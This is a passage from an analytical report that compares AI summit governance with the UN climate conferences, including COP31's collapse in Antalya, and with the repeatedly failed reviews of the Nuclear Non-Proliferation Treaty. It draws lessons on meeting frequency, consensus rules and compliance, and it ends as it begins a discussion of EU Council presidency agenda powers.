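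The interim AI meetings that Velasco and colleagues propose could provide a better test if organisers planned it in advance. They could randomly choose half of a group of similar commitments from one summit for review at the interim meeting, then compare how many commitments participants had carried out in each half by the next summit.

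## Did annual climate conferences raise ambition or harden positions?

Governments have held 31 UN climate conferences (COPs) in 32 years, missing only 2020. The latest, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, ended without the political agreement its organisers wanted. Eleven days later, the UN's climate chief announced changes to the process.

### How the climate calendar works

Each COP brings together the parties to the 1992 climate convention, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Officials do much of the detailed work in two technical committees, though ministers get most of the attention. The committees meet in Bonn every June and again at the COP, as the Indian news site The Quint explains. A permanent secretariat in Bonn prepares documents and advises whichever country holds the presidency.

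COP decisions need consensus, meaning that no party formally objects. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they have used draft rules of procedure since the first COP. A conference president can sometimes overrule a lone objector, as the Mexican president of the 2010 conference did with Bolivia, but overruling a large group would be much harder.

The Paris Agreement adds slower cycles to the yearly meetings.

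| Event | How often | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| COP | Every year | November 2026, November 2027 |
| Technical sessions | Twice a year | June, and during the COP |
| Progress report from each country | Every two years | Next due on 31 December 2026 |
| Global stocktake, a review of collective progress | Every five years | 2023, 2028 |
| New national pledges | Every five years | 2025, 2030 |

Under the Paris Agreement, governments choose their own pledges, but each pledge should go further than the last. A global stocktake of progress comes two years before new pledges are due, so governments can see how far they are falling short while they can still adjust their plans. The agreement has no fines for weak or late pledges and relies mainly on publicity and pressure from other governments. The AI summits have no date by which every participant must renew its promises.

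### Lower forecasts and cheaper energy

The strongest evidence for the climate process is that forecasts of global warming have come down. Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, writes in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) that the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without UN cooperation. It is now heading for about 2.6°C if governments carry out all their current pledges.

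Stiell makes a causal claim, but his figures only compare forecasts from before and after. The Antalya presidency used the same numbers more carefully in a draft agreement, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), where the 4°C comes from "some projections" made before Paris. Other early estimates were lower. The UN Environment Programme's 2015 Emissions Gap Report projected about 3 to 3.5°C if governments kept their first pledges. Measured from there, the improvement is only about half as large. But governments had written those pledges for the Paris conference, so this comparison leaves out whatever the conference had already achieved.

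The forecasts also depend on whether governments keep their pledges. The 2025 Emissions Gap Report estimated warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments fully carried out their pledges, but 2.8°C under existing policies. A year earlier, the range for pledges was 2.6 to 2.8°C, and about 0.1°C of the drop came from changes in method. A difference of 0.1°C between two forecasts is therefore weak evidence of whether a conference worked.

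The main rival explanation is that clean energy has become cheaper. Stiell reports that renewables made up over 85% of the power capacity added worldwide last year, and more than 90% of new renewable projects produce electricity more cheaply than fossil fuel equivalents. Many governments and companies would build such projects without a climate treaty. In *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, Paul (2026) reports that Jan Rosenow of Oxford University expects renewables to overtake coal as the largest source of electricity this year, whatever happened in the negotiations.

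The two explanations overlap, though, because public policy helped to make clean energy cheap. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the world's total capacity has doubled. After $n$ doublings, the price is therefore about

$P_n = P_0 \times 0.8^n$.

Capacity has doubled about eleven times since 2000, which on this formula cuts the price by more than 90%. If subsidies adopted because of the climate talks account for one of those doublings, they made panels 20% cheaper for everybody. Nobody knows how many doublings the talks caused, if any. Some of the most important early subsidies, such as Germany's, also had strong domestic support.

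Climate finance is a better place to look for an effect of the talks, since commercial investors have little reason to pay for a poor country's flood defences. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They missed that deadline but, according to the Antalya draft, exceeded the target by a growing margin in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Some governments may have relabelled existing aid to reach it. Still, the goal was set at a COP, and developing countries could complain at every later COP that it remained unmet. Regular meetings seem to have helped here.

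The Paris cycle has also made national targets widespread. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had filed pledges for the current round, and 80 had long-term plans for cutting emissions. The process almost certainly caused governments to write these documents in this form and at roughly the same time. It is much harder to tell whether it caused them to emit less.

### Late pledges

The current pledges were due in February 2025, and only about a dozen of the 195 parties filed on time. Steig and colleagues noted that 64 had filed by the end of an extended deadline that September. By the opening of the Antalya conference, 163 had filed, or about five in six, some of them more than a year late. In its *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, judged the pledges too weak as well as too late.

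The delays undermined the cycle, in which governments are meant to compare their pledges before a COP and respond to any shortfall there. With so many pledges missing, governments at the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, had incomplete information to work from.

Most companies that signed the Seoul pledges were more punctual than governments were with their climate pledges, but the companies that missed their deadline never caught up, whereas climate pledges kept arriving for 21 months. The comparison is rough, because a pledge to the UN is a treaty obligation and a plan for a whole economy takes longer to write than a company policy. Still, late governments had to face the other parties again in Bonn and Belém, while nobody at later AI summits asked the late companies for their frameworks.

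### Bigger conferences and items that keep coming back

About 4,000 people attended the first COP in Berlin in 1995. More than 80,000 went to Dubai in 2023, and about 56,000 registered for Belém. Many of them were campaigners, company representatives and journalists who took no part in the negotiations. Their presence may spread ideas and put pressure on ministers, or it may have little effect.

Before the Belém conference, governments proposed adding eight items to an already packed agenda. Old items are hard to remove because draft Rule 16 automatically carries any unfinished item over to the next session's agenda unless the COP decides otherwise. A government therefore can't get rid of an item by blocking it, but it loses little by delaying it another year.

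The programme on cutting emissions is an example. Governments use it to discuss what they are doing and what stands in their way, and in Antalya they had to review it and decide whether it should continue. *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that all of them said they wanted it to, but they failed to agree because of a paragraph on taking the global stocktake into account "as appropriate". The European Union and the small island states wanted a clear link to the stocktake. Russia and the Arab Group thought this would turn an exchange of experiences into a way of telling countries what to do. China, on behalf of a group of developing countries, proposed deleting the paragraph, but Russia replied that it objected to the whole decision. The conference president then applied Rule 16. Peru, speaking for several Latin American countries, complained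 that the programme's dialogues had failed to raise ambition.

Fossil fuels are the bigger example. In Dubai in 2023, all the parties, including Saudi Arabia, agreed to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. John Verdieck of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental group, told Paul that it had taken almost 30 years to get an explicit reference to fossil fuels into a final text. In Belém, supporters of a plan for the transition couldn't get it into the formal outcome and accepted a voluntary "roadmap" outside the UN process (see Carbon Brief's *COP30 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Belem*). In Antalya, three years after Dubai, governments couldn't even agree to repeat the Dubai wording.

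Positions do seem to have hardened, but repeated meetings may not be the reason. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 talks elude consensus on fossil fuels, deforestation* summarises an Earth Negotiations Bulletin analysis, which found that negotiators in Belém increasingly blamed each other and raised procedural objections. The analysts attributed this to a stronger emphasis on national sovereignty and domestic red lines. Like most of the causes of ossification that Depledge lists, those pressures have little to do with how often negotiators meet.

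A yearly calendar does bring hardened disputes back quickly. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that negotiators meeting in Bonn in June 2026 failed to agree in numerous areas, and that many diplomats lamented a loss of trust. Their next meeting, in Antalya, was only five months later.

### Two presidents in Antalya

Australia and Turkey both wanted to host COP31. Australia had campaigned for three years to hold it in Adelaide, but choosing a host also requires consensus. According to Wikipedia's *2026 United Nations Climate Change Conference*, the conference would have moved to Bonn if neither country had given way. They reached an unusual compromise, which the Turkish presidency explained at a United Nations briefing. Turkey would host the conference and run the "action agenda" of voluntary initiatives, while Australia would supply a president of negotiations. Fiji would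 host a preparatory meeting for the Pacific.

Murat Kurum, Turkey's environment minister, chaired the formal sessions and declared decisions adopted. Chris Bowen, Australia's climate minister, led the search for a text everybody could accept. The arrangement solved the quarrel over hosting, but it gave delegations two presidents to lobby. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that several developing countries took their complaints to the Australians first, and that a larger group then met the Turkish team. One negotiator suggested that Turkey take over the negotiations.

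The conference opened on 9 November and was due to end on the 20th. Its most visible product was meant to be the Antalya Pact, a "cover decision", which is a political statement that accompanies the detailed decisions. Unresolved technical work delayed the end of the first week. Kung (2026), in *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*, describes a session that began at one in the morning on 15 November, where the two presidents set out their plan for the rest of the talks. Delegates saw no new version of the main texts between 19 November and the early hours of the 22nd. By then many had left, and the organisers worried that too few would remain to take decisions.

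In the final draft, the presidency reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C but accepted that temperatures would exceed it in the coming years. It set a target for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035 and called for a huge expansion of carbon capture (Das (2026), *COP31 ends with no major deal*). The draft recalled the Dubai decision "in its entirety" but no longer contained the words "fossil fuels".

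At least 32 countries rejected it, including the 27 members of the European Union, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). Britain, Norway, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize and the Marshall Islands also objected. The session closed on the evening of 22 November, two days late, making COP31 the longest COP ever.

### What the governments still agreed

COP31 negotiators agreed on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*), though some newspapers wrongly reported that the conference had ended without any agreement. Climate researchers quoted by Carbon Brief describe cover decisions as "add-ons to the formal negotiation process", so most of the required work could go ahead without one.

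| Item | Result in Antalya |
|---|---|
| Antalya Pact | Not adopted |
| Climate finance programme | Rules agreed for 2027 and 2028 |
| Help for workers and communities as economies move off fossil fuels | Programme extended by three years, with details of a new mechanism left for COP32 |
| Adaptation Fund | Will now serve only the Paris Agreement |
| Programme on cutting emissions | Passed to the next session under Rule 16 |
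| Guidance on what national pledges should contain | Passed to the next session under Rule 16 |
| How the process takes decisions | Passed to the next session under Rule 16 |

The count of 36 should be treated with the same caution as the G7's nine declarations. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes important parts of the outcome as fairly limited or procedural. The finance programme, for example, gives sceptics a strong example of meetings that produce more meetings. It consists of written submissions, workshops, workshop summaries, online dialogues and a yearly report, with further discussion at the next two COPs.

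*Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028* (Palmuu, 2026) reports that developing countries nevertheless regarded the programme as a big win. Rich countries had resisted putting the item on the agenda. A government that wants money and has little leverage may reasonably value a guaranteed place to ask for it, even if its first few requests are refused.

Governments also acted outside the negotiations. About 80 signed a voluntary pledge to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35%, the same target as in the failed pact. They could do this despite the deadlock because the pledge didn't need other countries' consent. But the share is now just over 20%, and nobody will know for years whether the signatories are doing more than they would have done anyway.

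The objectors accepted a public failure because they thought a weak text would do harm. If the parties had cared only about appearing to cooperate, they could have adopted a vague text and finished on time. This counts against the idea that governments treat the wording as empty ritual, but the parties still failed to agree on something useful.

### Who was to blame

Each side had prepared its explanation for the failure before the final session began. Jennifer Allan, who was in the hall, describes the dispute in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026). The European Union, Panama and some island states said the pact failed because it did not name fossil fuels. The African Group and many other developing countries said that rich countries had not paid what they promised. The draft repeated a promise to triple finance for adapting to climate change but gave no baseline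 or amount, and it no longer included a proposal for at least $120 billion a year.

The first explanation got more attention, and Allan thinks this is partly because of how Kurum ran the session. The EU spoke early and without interruption. Ghana's minister, speaking for 54 African countries, was about a minute into her statement when Kurum cut her off to finish his own introduction. He later apologised, and she started again. While developing countries were still speaking about money, the EU delegation walked out to meet the press. The African Group had objections to the pact but had been willing to accept it.

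Kurmelovs (2026) reports in *Global Leaders Fail to Agree on a Path Forward on Climate Change* that the Europeans blamed Saudi Arabia and Russia. Poorer countries' governments accused the Europeans of hypocrisy for demanding an end to fossil fuels and refusing to pay for it. Chatterjee and Kung put most of the blame on the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation for developing countries, and rely on unnamed negotiators for what happened in private.

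The two presidencies also gave somewhat different accounts. Turkish sources said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, and that the EU then raised objections about trade. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes Bowen telling the Australian broadcaster ABC that the Saudis had insisted "these words must be out". Both accounts can be true if Saudi Arabia accepted a citation of the Dubai decision without the words themselves, which is roughly what the final draft contained.

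Restoring the deleted words might not have satisfied the Marshall Islands, which also objected to the support for carbon capture because its negotiators thought it would help oil and gas producers. Critics faulted the leadership too. The Indian newspaper *The Hindu* criticized the presidency for pushing for a cover text too early, and some people in Australia called for Bowen's resignation, according to *COP flop triggers backlash in Australia; Pacific nations express despair* (Menon and Jackson, 2026).

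Claims about how many countries took each side deserve particular suspicion. About 130 countries signed a letter asking for the outcome to reflect the Dubai commitment, and some reporters treated them all as opponents of the pact. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries whose negotiating groups did not support the fossil fuel roadmap. The convention has only 198 parties, so at least 30 or so must appear in both counts. Some of these may have wanted the Dubai commitment repeated without the new roadmap, while others may have found it easier to sign a letter than to break with their negotiating group.

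### Votes, smaller meetings or fewer meetings

Before the collapse, governments had already spent part of the first week arguing about how the process should work. The Environmental Integrity Group, a negotiating bloc that includes Mexico and Switzerland, made the most detailed proposal. Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP we need*, quotes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of it:

- COPs every two to three years, in line with the stocktake
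- smaller delegations, with a cap on their size
- plans covering several years
- a higher bar for adding items to the agenda, and expiry dates for those on hold
- formal rules of procedure, including one on voting

The spacing would suit the Paris cycle, which has a stocktake in 2028, pledges in 2030 and another stocktake in 2033. Governments would have more time between conferences to carry out what they had agreed. But if they failed to agree on an item, they would have to wait two or three years to try again instead of one, unless officials could settle it in Bonn. If annual conferences had stopped after Antalya, for example, governments might not have agreed on operating rules for the mechanism to help fossil fuel workers until 2028.

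In November 2024, the Club of Rome, a think tank, organised an open letter whose signatories included the former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon and the former UN climate chief Christiana Figueres. They said the COPs were no longer fit for purpose and called for smaller, more frequent meetings focused on carrying out existing promises. They also wanted only countries that supported a move away from fossil energy to hold the presidency. Figueres soon stressed that the signatories still considered the process essential and wanted to improve it. Critics who agree that the conferences are too big therefore disagree about whether they are held too often.

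Small and vulnerable states have the most to lose from fewer meetings. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and almost no economic leverage, but at a COP its minister speaks in the same hall as China's. In Antalya, these states focused more on how decisions are made than on how often meetings are held. Tuvalu, supported by Monaco, asked for a proper discussion of voting. Panama went further. *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes a letter in which it threatened to object to any decision that left the current rules unreformed. It wanted decisions to pass by simple majority when consensus failed. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, said that a small group of states should no longer be able to block everyone else.

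The Arab Group replied that consensus was the only way forward. The parties did not discuss an older voting proposal from Papua New Guinea and Mexico, because they had put it on hold when they adopted the agenda. Governments that benefit from the consensus rule can use it to block any change to the rule.

Voting might also have disappointed its supporters. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the Antalya Pact despite its flaws. Under simple-majority voting, 32 or so objectors could not have stopped it, and Panama and Vanuatu would have been left with a text they found intolerable. The presidency might have written a stronger text if it had needed only a majority. But a vote cannot make an outvoted oil producer pump less oil, and governments would still choose their own pledges.

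A seat at the conference does not guarantee a hearing, as the interruption of Ghana's minister showed. Rekers and Rekers (2026), in *After Antalya*, make a similar point about South American civil society groups. They argue that reformers should consider not only voting but also who can attend, follow the talks and be heard. A cap on delegations might help small states by reducing competition for a minister's time, but it could shut out observers who already struggle to get in.

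The European Union has begun planning its own reforms while relying more on smaller coalitions of willing countries, according to Euronews' *EU pushes to overhaul UN climate summits after COP31 collapse* (2026). Those coalitions can move faster, but countries outside them have no say in the decisions.

Stiell's changes, announced on 3 December 2026, are more modest and keep the yearly meeting and consensus. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) notes that some had called for much deeper reform. Stiell wants each COP to build on the one before under a multi-year plan. The secretariat would work more systematically with the previous, current and next presidencies, give them stronger advice and spend more of the year talking to governments about likely obstacles.

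This is close to the troika and core team that Velasco and colleagues recommend for the AI summits, but it comes from a process that has had a permanent secretariat for three decades. A secretariat can keep records and still fail to provide continuity if each new presidency can ignore its advice. One for the AI summits would have the same problem unless hosts gave up some control over the agenda.

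Stiell describes COP32, which opens in Addis Ababa on 8 November 2027, as the next test of whether the conferences can build on each other. Its negotiators will start with the disagreements left open in Antalya, including one over the rules for settling disputes.

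## Do nuclear treaty reviews still work after repeated failure?

Reviews of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty take place much less often than the climate conferences, and their recent record is worse. In May 2026 governments ended a four-week review conference in New York without agreeing on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. It was the first time three reviews in a row had failed.

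### How the review cycle works

The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. It recognises five of them (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) as nuclear-weapon states, which must pursue disarmament under Article VI. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The review conference meets every five years, after three annual preparatory sessions, as MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* explains. At the conference, three committees discuss disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and peaceful nuclear energy. The conference president then tries to write a final document that every government can accept.

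The treaty does not require such a document. Hartwell and Spilman (2026) point out in *The False Binary*, a brief from the nuclear think tank BASIC, that governments have to review the treaty but can decide what, if anything, to write down. Deciding by consensus is also a custom rather than a requirement. NPT conferences have voting rules, unlike the climate conferences, but governments are very reluctant to use them.

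### Eleven conferences, four final documents

The table's reasons for failure come from Hartwell and Spilman for the conferences up to 2022, and from Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) for the latest one.

| Year | Final document? | What governments agreed, or why they failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | A short declaration of support for the treaty, with concern about the arms race |
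| 1980 | No | Disputes over slow disarmament, a nuclear test ban and security guarantees for states without nuclear weapons |
| 1985 | Yes | A declaration of support, with the most divisive issues in a separate document |
| 1990 | No | Disagreement over wording on a test ban |
| 1995 | No, but other decisions | No agreed review, but an indefinite extension of the treaty and a stronger review process |
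| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen practical steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | American refusal to build on the thirteen steps, problems with procedure, and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes, in part | A 64-point action plan, with the review of the past five years left as the president's own text |
| 2015 | No | A dispute over a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russian objections to wording on Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia occupies |
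| 2026 | No | No agreement on a paragraph about Iran, with other disputes unresolved |

The first nine conferences took place five years apart. Governments agreed on a final document at four of them, failed at four, and did something in between in 1995. The interval can't explain why some worked and others didn't, because it was the same each time. It might still affect how often reviews succeed on average, but the NPT has never kept to a different schedule for long enough to find out. (After the pandemic delay, governments shortened the next cycle to four years.)

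World politics has been a poor guide to how individual review conferences turn out. The 1985 conference succeeded although the superpowers' arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. So did the 2000 conference, although India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons two years earlier and all three preparatory sessions had ended without agreed recommendations. The 2005 conference failed badly after observers had thought it would be easy. Observers expected little of the 2022 conference, but only Russia's last-minute objections prevented agreement.

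Three failures in a row could also be partly bad luck. Governments succeeded at four of the seven conferences up to 2010, leaving out 1995. If the odds had stayed the same, the chance of three straight failures would be $(3/7)^3$, or about 8%. That is low enough to suggest that something has changed, but seven conferences are a small sample.

### The 2026 conference

The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated his first draft early to leave more time for negotiation. It was 13 pages long, and the final version was only eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the biggest changes were to the section on disarmament. Among the passages that disappeared were references to:

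- the urgency of disarmament
- promises not to use nuclear weapons first
- a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February 2026
- human control over nuclear weapons

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments, even while accusing each other of building up their arsenals and secretly testing weapons. This left mainly a call for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks. Viet also dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because of Russian objections. He told the delegates that he had aimed "to make everyone equally unhappy" and had made some progress. The loss of those paragraphs displeased Japan, South Korea and some European governments.

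The paragraph on Iran stayed in brackets, which mark wording that negotiators haven't agreed on. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, for the second time in eight months. The American delegation insisted on a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards.

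Viet could have put the draft to the conference anyway. That would have forced whichever government disliked the wording more to object publicly, as Russia had to in 2022. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, a specialist's account of the final day, Elbahtimy (2026) calls this one of a president's most formidable levers. Viet chose not to use it. He told reporters that he wanted to remain neutral, and that no state had blocked consensus, since he had seen there was none to block.

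With nobody formally responsible for the failure, each side blamed others. The American representative said his government had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the other members hostage. Russia's delegate complained that many delegations had come only to settle political scores.

Some specialists think the Iran paragraph was the main problem. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes each of the three recent failures as a deadlock over a single regional issue and concludes that reviews should not focus on such issues. But Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the disputes over North Korea and Ukraine might have prevented agreement even if the Iran dispute had not. Elbahtimy adds that even many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the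 diluted draft passed. If so, removing the Iran paragraph might only have produced a document that few governments wanted.

### What governments lost and what they saved

The most concrete loss was a plan for other governments to question the nuclear-weapon states in person about their reports. Elbahtimy explains that earlier drafts had provided for interactive sessions in every review cycle. The final draft provided for a "private plenary" in the next cycle only, which would probably have excluded international organisations and civil society.

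On the final afternoon the United States proposed saving the paragraphs on reform as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected, and China's representative said that governments could not pick out one part of a package. Iran also opposed the idea, according to Chatham House.

A month earlier, Hartwell and Spilman had recommended preparing for this kind of partial outcome. They argued that governments defined success too narrowly, and cited the 1995 and 2010 reviews as examples of more flexible formats. Their history is sound, but the American proposal ran into the obstacle they were trying to avoid, because shortening a document usually doesn't take away a government's ability to block it.

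Governments did agree on when to meet again. A United Nations transcript records that on 21 May the Netherlands, speaking for 31 countries, proposed holding the next conference in 2030 after two preparatory sessions instead of three. There was no consensus for that either. The next morning, a few hours before the conference failed, governments settled on the usual pattern, with preparatory sessions in 2028, 2029 and 2030 and a conference in 2031 (United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026)). Sceptics could reasonably see this as ritual, but a government that still hoped to repair the process would also have wanted those meetings.

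### Attempts to repair the process

Governments first tried to strengthen the reviews in 1995. Until then, preparatory sessions had dealt mainly with procedure, and conferences had mostly looked back at the previous five years. Governments decided that preparatory sessions should also discuss substance and each conference should set out what to do next.

The thirteen steps of 2000 were an early result of the revised procedures, but problems with those procedures also contributed to the failure in 2005. Governments agreed on final documents at two of the four conferences before the change and two of the six after it. That is too few conferences to show that the reform did harm, but there is no sign that it made agreement more likely.

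The next attempt at reform began at the failed 2022 conference, where governments did agree to set up a working group. It met in Vienna for five days in July 2023, with 101 states taking part. States made many proposals, including reviewing the treaty article by article and abolishing some of the conference's smaller bodies, according to the European Leadership Network's *An overview of State Parties' proposals submitted to the Working Group* (2023).

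*Behind the Scenes* (Potter, 2023) gives an inside account of why the group stalled. The group began well, because most delegates stopped reading prepared statements and talked to each other. Many of them wanted the nuclear-weapon states to report on their warheads in a standard format and answer questions. Britain, France and the United States were open to setting aside time for this. Russia argued that frequent reports would be expensive, that every state should have to write them, and that too much dialogue could lead people to "get off topic".

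On the last day, a diplomat from the Philippines suggested that governments simply reserve time at future meetings to discuss the reports. Late that evening, China said it would accept a version of this if one reference was removed, but Russia still wanted substantial changes. Many heads of delegation had already left, so the chair gave up. The United Nations' official *Report of the working group on further strengthening the review process* (2023) says only that the group could not reach consensus on its recommendations.

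Potter describes the preparatory session that began the following Monday as "an exercise in futility". Delegates made nearly 100 statements, many of them repetitive. One newcomer asked, "What is the purpose of this exercise?" Iran then refused to allow the chair's summary into the meeting's documents, even as a paper in his own name. Potter thinks Iran would have lost a vote, but the chair did not want to abandon consensus, so he withdrew the summary.

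VCDNP's *The 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee and the Working Group* (2023) describes a panel that October where speakers were more hopeful, noting that many states were willing to take the reform proposals forward. But Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations or a decision* reports that the 2025 preparatory session also ended without a decision on reform or recommendations for the conference. The American proposal then failed in 2026. After three years of meetings, the idea of questioning the nuclear-weapon states had become weaker, and governments still hadn't adopted it.

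The long gaps between conferences may contribute to the problem. Potter found that very few delegations in 2023 had a member who had attended the 2010 or 2015 conference. Diplomats repeated their predecessors' statements without knowing how flexible those predecessors had been in private. By 2031, it will be 21 years since anyone negotiated a successful final document. More frequent conferences would give diplomats more practice at negotiating, although the yearly preparatory sessions have done little to preserve that skill.

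### Is the review becoming irrelevant?

Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (October 2026) calls the review process the best way to deal with problems such as nuclear buildups, but one that "is becoming irrelevant". The American representative had suggested much the same in May. Elbahtimy thinks a treaty depends on political authority as well as its legal text, and that its members weaken it when they can't agree on its purpose. He calls the argument that final documents don't matter "self-soothing".

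Others say that too much attention goes to the document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged governments to take the three failures very seriously but stressed that their legal obligations remain. Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, went further, saying in RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026) that Russia did not see the missing document as a tragedy, because the treaty was still in force and every member had agreed to continue the review cycle. He is right on both points, but Russia blocked the 2022 document and resisted reform in 2023, so it has an obvious reason to play down the damage.

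Review meetings that end without a final document can still put pressure on governments. In 2026 several Western European states had to defend the presence of American nuclear weapons on allied territory. The United States tried to delete the draft's support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, but failed because most other governments insisted on keeping it. At France's urging, the United States also joined France and Britain in a statement supporting better ways to detect very small nuclear tests. This was a new public position from three nuclear-weapon states and did not depend on the final document, though nobody knows yet whether they will act on it.

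By the 2026 conference, no state had left the treaty after the run of failed reviews, though one might expect departures if the reviews held the treaty together. North Korea is the only state ever to announce its withdrawal, and it did so in January 2003, less than three years after the successful 2000 review. One case can't settle much, but it shows that a good final document doesn't guarantee that every state will stay.

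The record on compliance is more worrying. The IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations without waiting for a review. The agency has since reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to a headline in the October issue of Arms Control Today. The treaty's enforcement procedures can therefore keep operating after a failed conference. But American and British representatives said in May that Iran was not cooperating fully with the inspectors, so the procedures were not working fully in the case where governments needed them most.

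Chatham House considers the treaty's overall record impressive, because far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. It is hard to give the review conferences much credit for this, because inspections, export controls and American promises to defend allies are also plausible causes and operate every year.

### Did governments keep the promises of 2000 and 2010?

If final documents matter, we would expect governments to do more after agreeing on one. Their record on six of the more specific promises is mixed. These six are only some of the promises in the thirteen steps and the 64-point plan, many of which are too vague to check.

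| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2000: bring the test-ban treaty into force early | Still not in force, with nine necessary ratifications missing, including those of China, Russia and the United States |
| 2000: no nuclear tests in the meantime | No announced test by the five nuclear-weapon states up to the 2026 conference, but American accusations of secret Russian and Chinese tests |
| 2000: negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons within five years | No treaty |
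| 2000: preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| 2010: bring New START into force | In force from 2011, but expired in 2026 without a replacement |
| 2010: hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | Not held that year, and still in dispute at the failed 2015 review |

New START is the clearest success, but the American and Russian presidents had signed it a few weeks before the 2010 conference. They would very probably have brought it into force anyway. Major progress has also followed failed reviews. The two superpowers signed START I, which cut their long-range arsenals, less than a year after the 1990 conference ended without a document. Hartwell and Spilman report that proposals from that conference also helped to shape the later agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. They see no clear relationship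 between consensus documents and progress, and this record supports them. (The British government funded their project, though BASIC says the report does not directly reflect its views.)

Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, likewise finds that states strongly support the treaty in speeches but follow through weakly. He mainly blames the nuclear-weapon states, none of which is now negotiating with another to limit its arsenal. For the first time since 1972, the United States and Russia have no agreed limits on their nuclear arsenals.

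The best evidence that a review can make a difference comes from 1995, even though governments failed to agree on a review that year. The treaty's initial 25-year term was ending, so they had to decide whether to extend it. States without nuclear weapons could ask for something in return for making it permanent, and they got the stronger review process and a set of disarmament goals. One goal was to finish negotiating the test-ban treaty by the end of 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, although they had already been working on the test ban since 1994.

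Governments produced a document on time but, like the AI companies after Seoul, found it much harder to do what it required. Three decades later the test ban still isn't in force. Since 1995 the review conferences have also had no comparable decision to make, because the treaty continues even if its members fail to agree. That protects the treaty from a bad conference but gives the nuclear-weapon states less reason to compromise.

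### How far the comparison with AI goes

The NPT can survive failed reviews because its members can still rely on legal obligations, a professional inspectorate and a body that can refer violations to the Security Council. The AI summits have no binding treaty and no inspections. If a summit fails, its participants have only earlier voluntary pledges and the work of the AI safety institutes to rely on. The NPT's survival is therefore weak evidence that the AI series could survive three failures in a row.

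NPT members have spent years seeking consensus on a session where the nuclear-weapon states would answer questions about their reports. Because AI summits aren't governed by a treaty, a host could invite companies to a similar session without getting 191 governments to agree, though it could not force the companies to come.

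## How far does the host decide the agenda and who attends?

The host of an AI summit can invite companies to answer questions, but it is equally free to leave safety off the programme. Chairs in other forums have less freedom. Researchers have measured a chair's influence most carefully in the six-month presidencies of the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate and adopt EU laws, usually together with the European Parliament.

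### Adding, delaying and excluding in the EU Council

The presidency chairs meetings at almost every level, from ministers down to the working parties of officials who settle most of a law's details. It has few formal powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the laws, each presidency inherits much of its agenda from earlier ones, and any member state can ask to add an item.

Many scholars therefore saw the presidency as responsibility without power. Tallberg (2003) disagreed in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, which distinguishes three ways to shape an agenda: adding new items (agenda-setting), giving existing items more or less weight, which can mean delaying them (agenda-structuring), and keeping items off (agenda exclusion).

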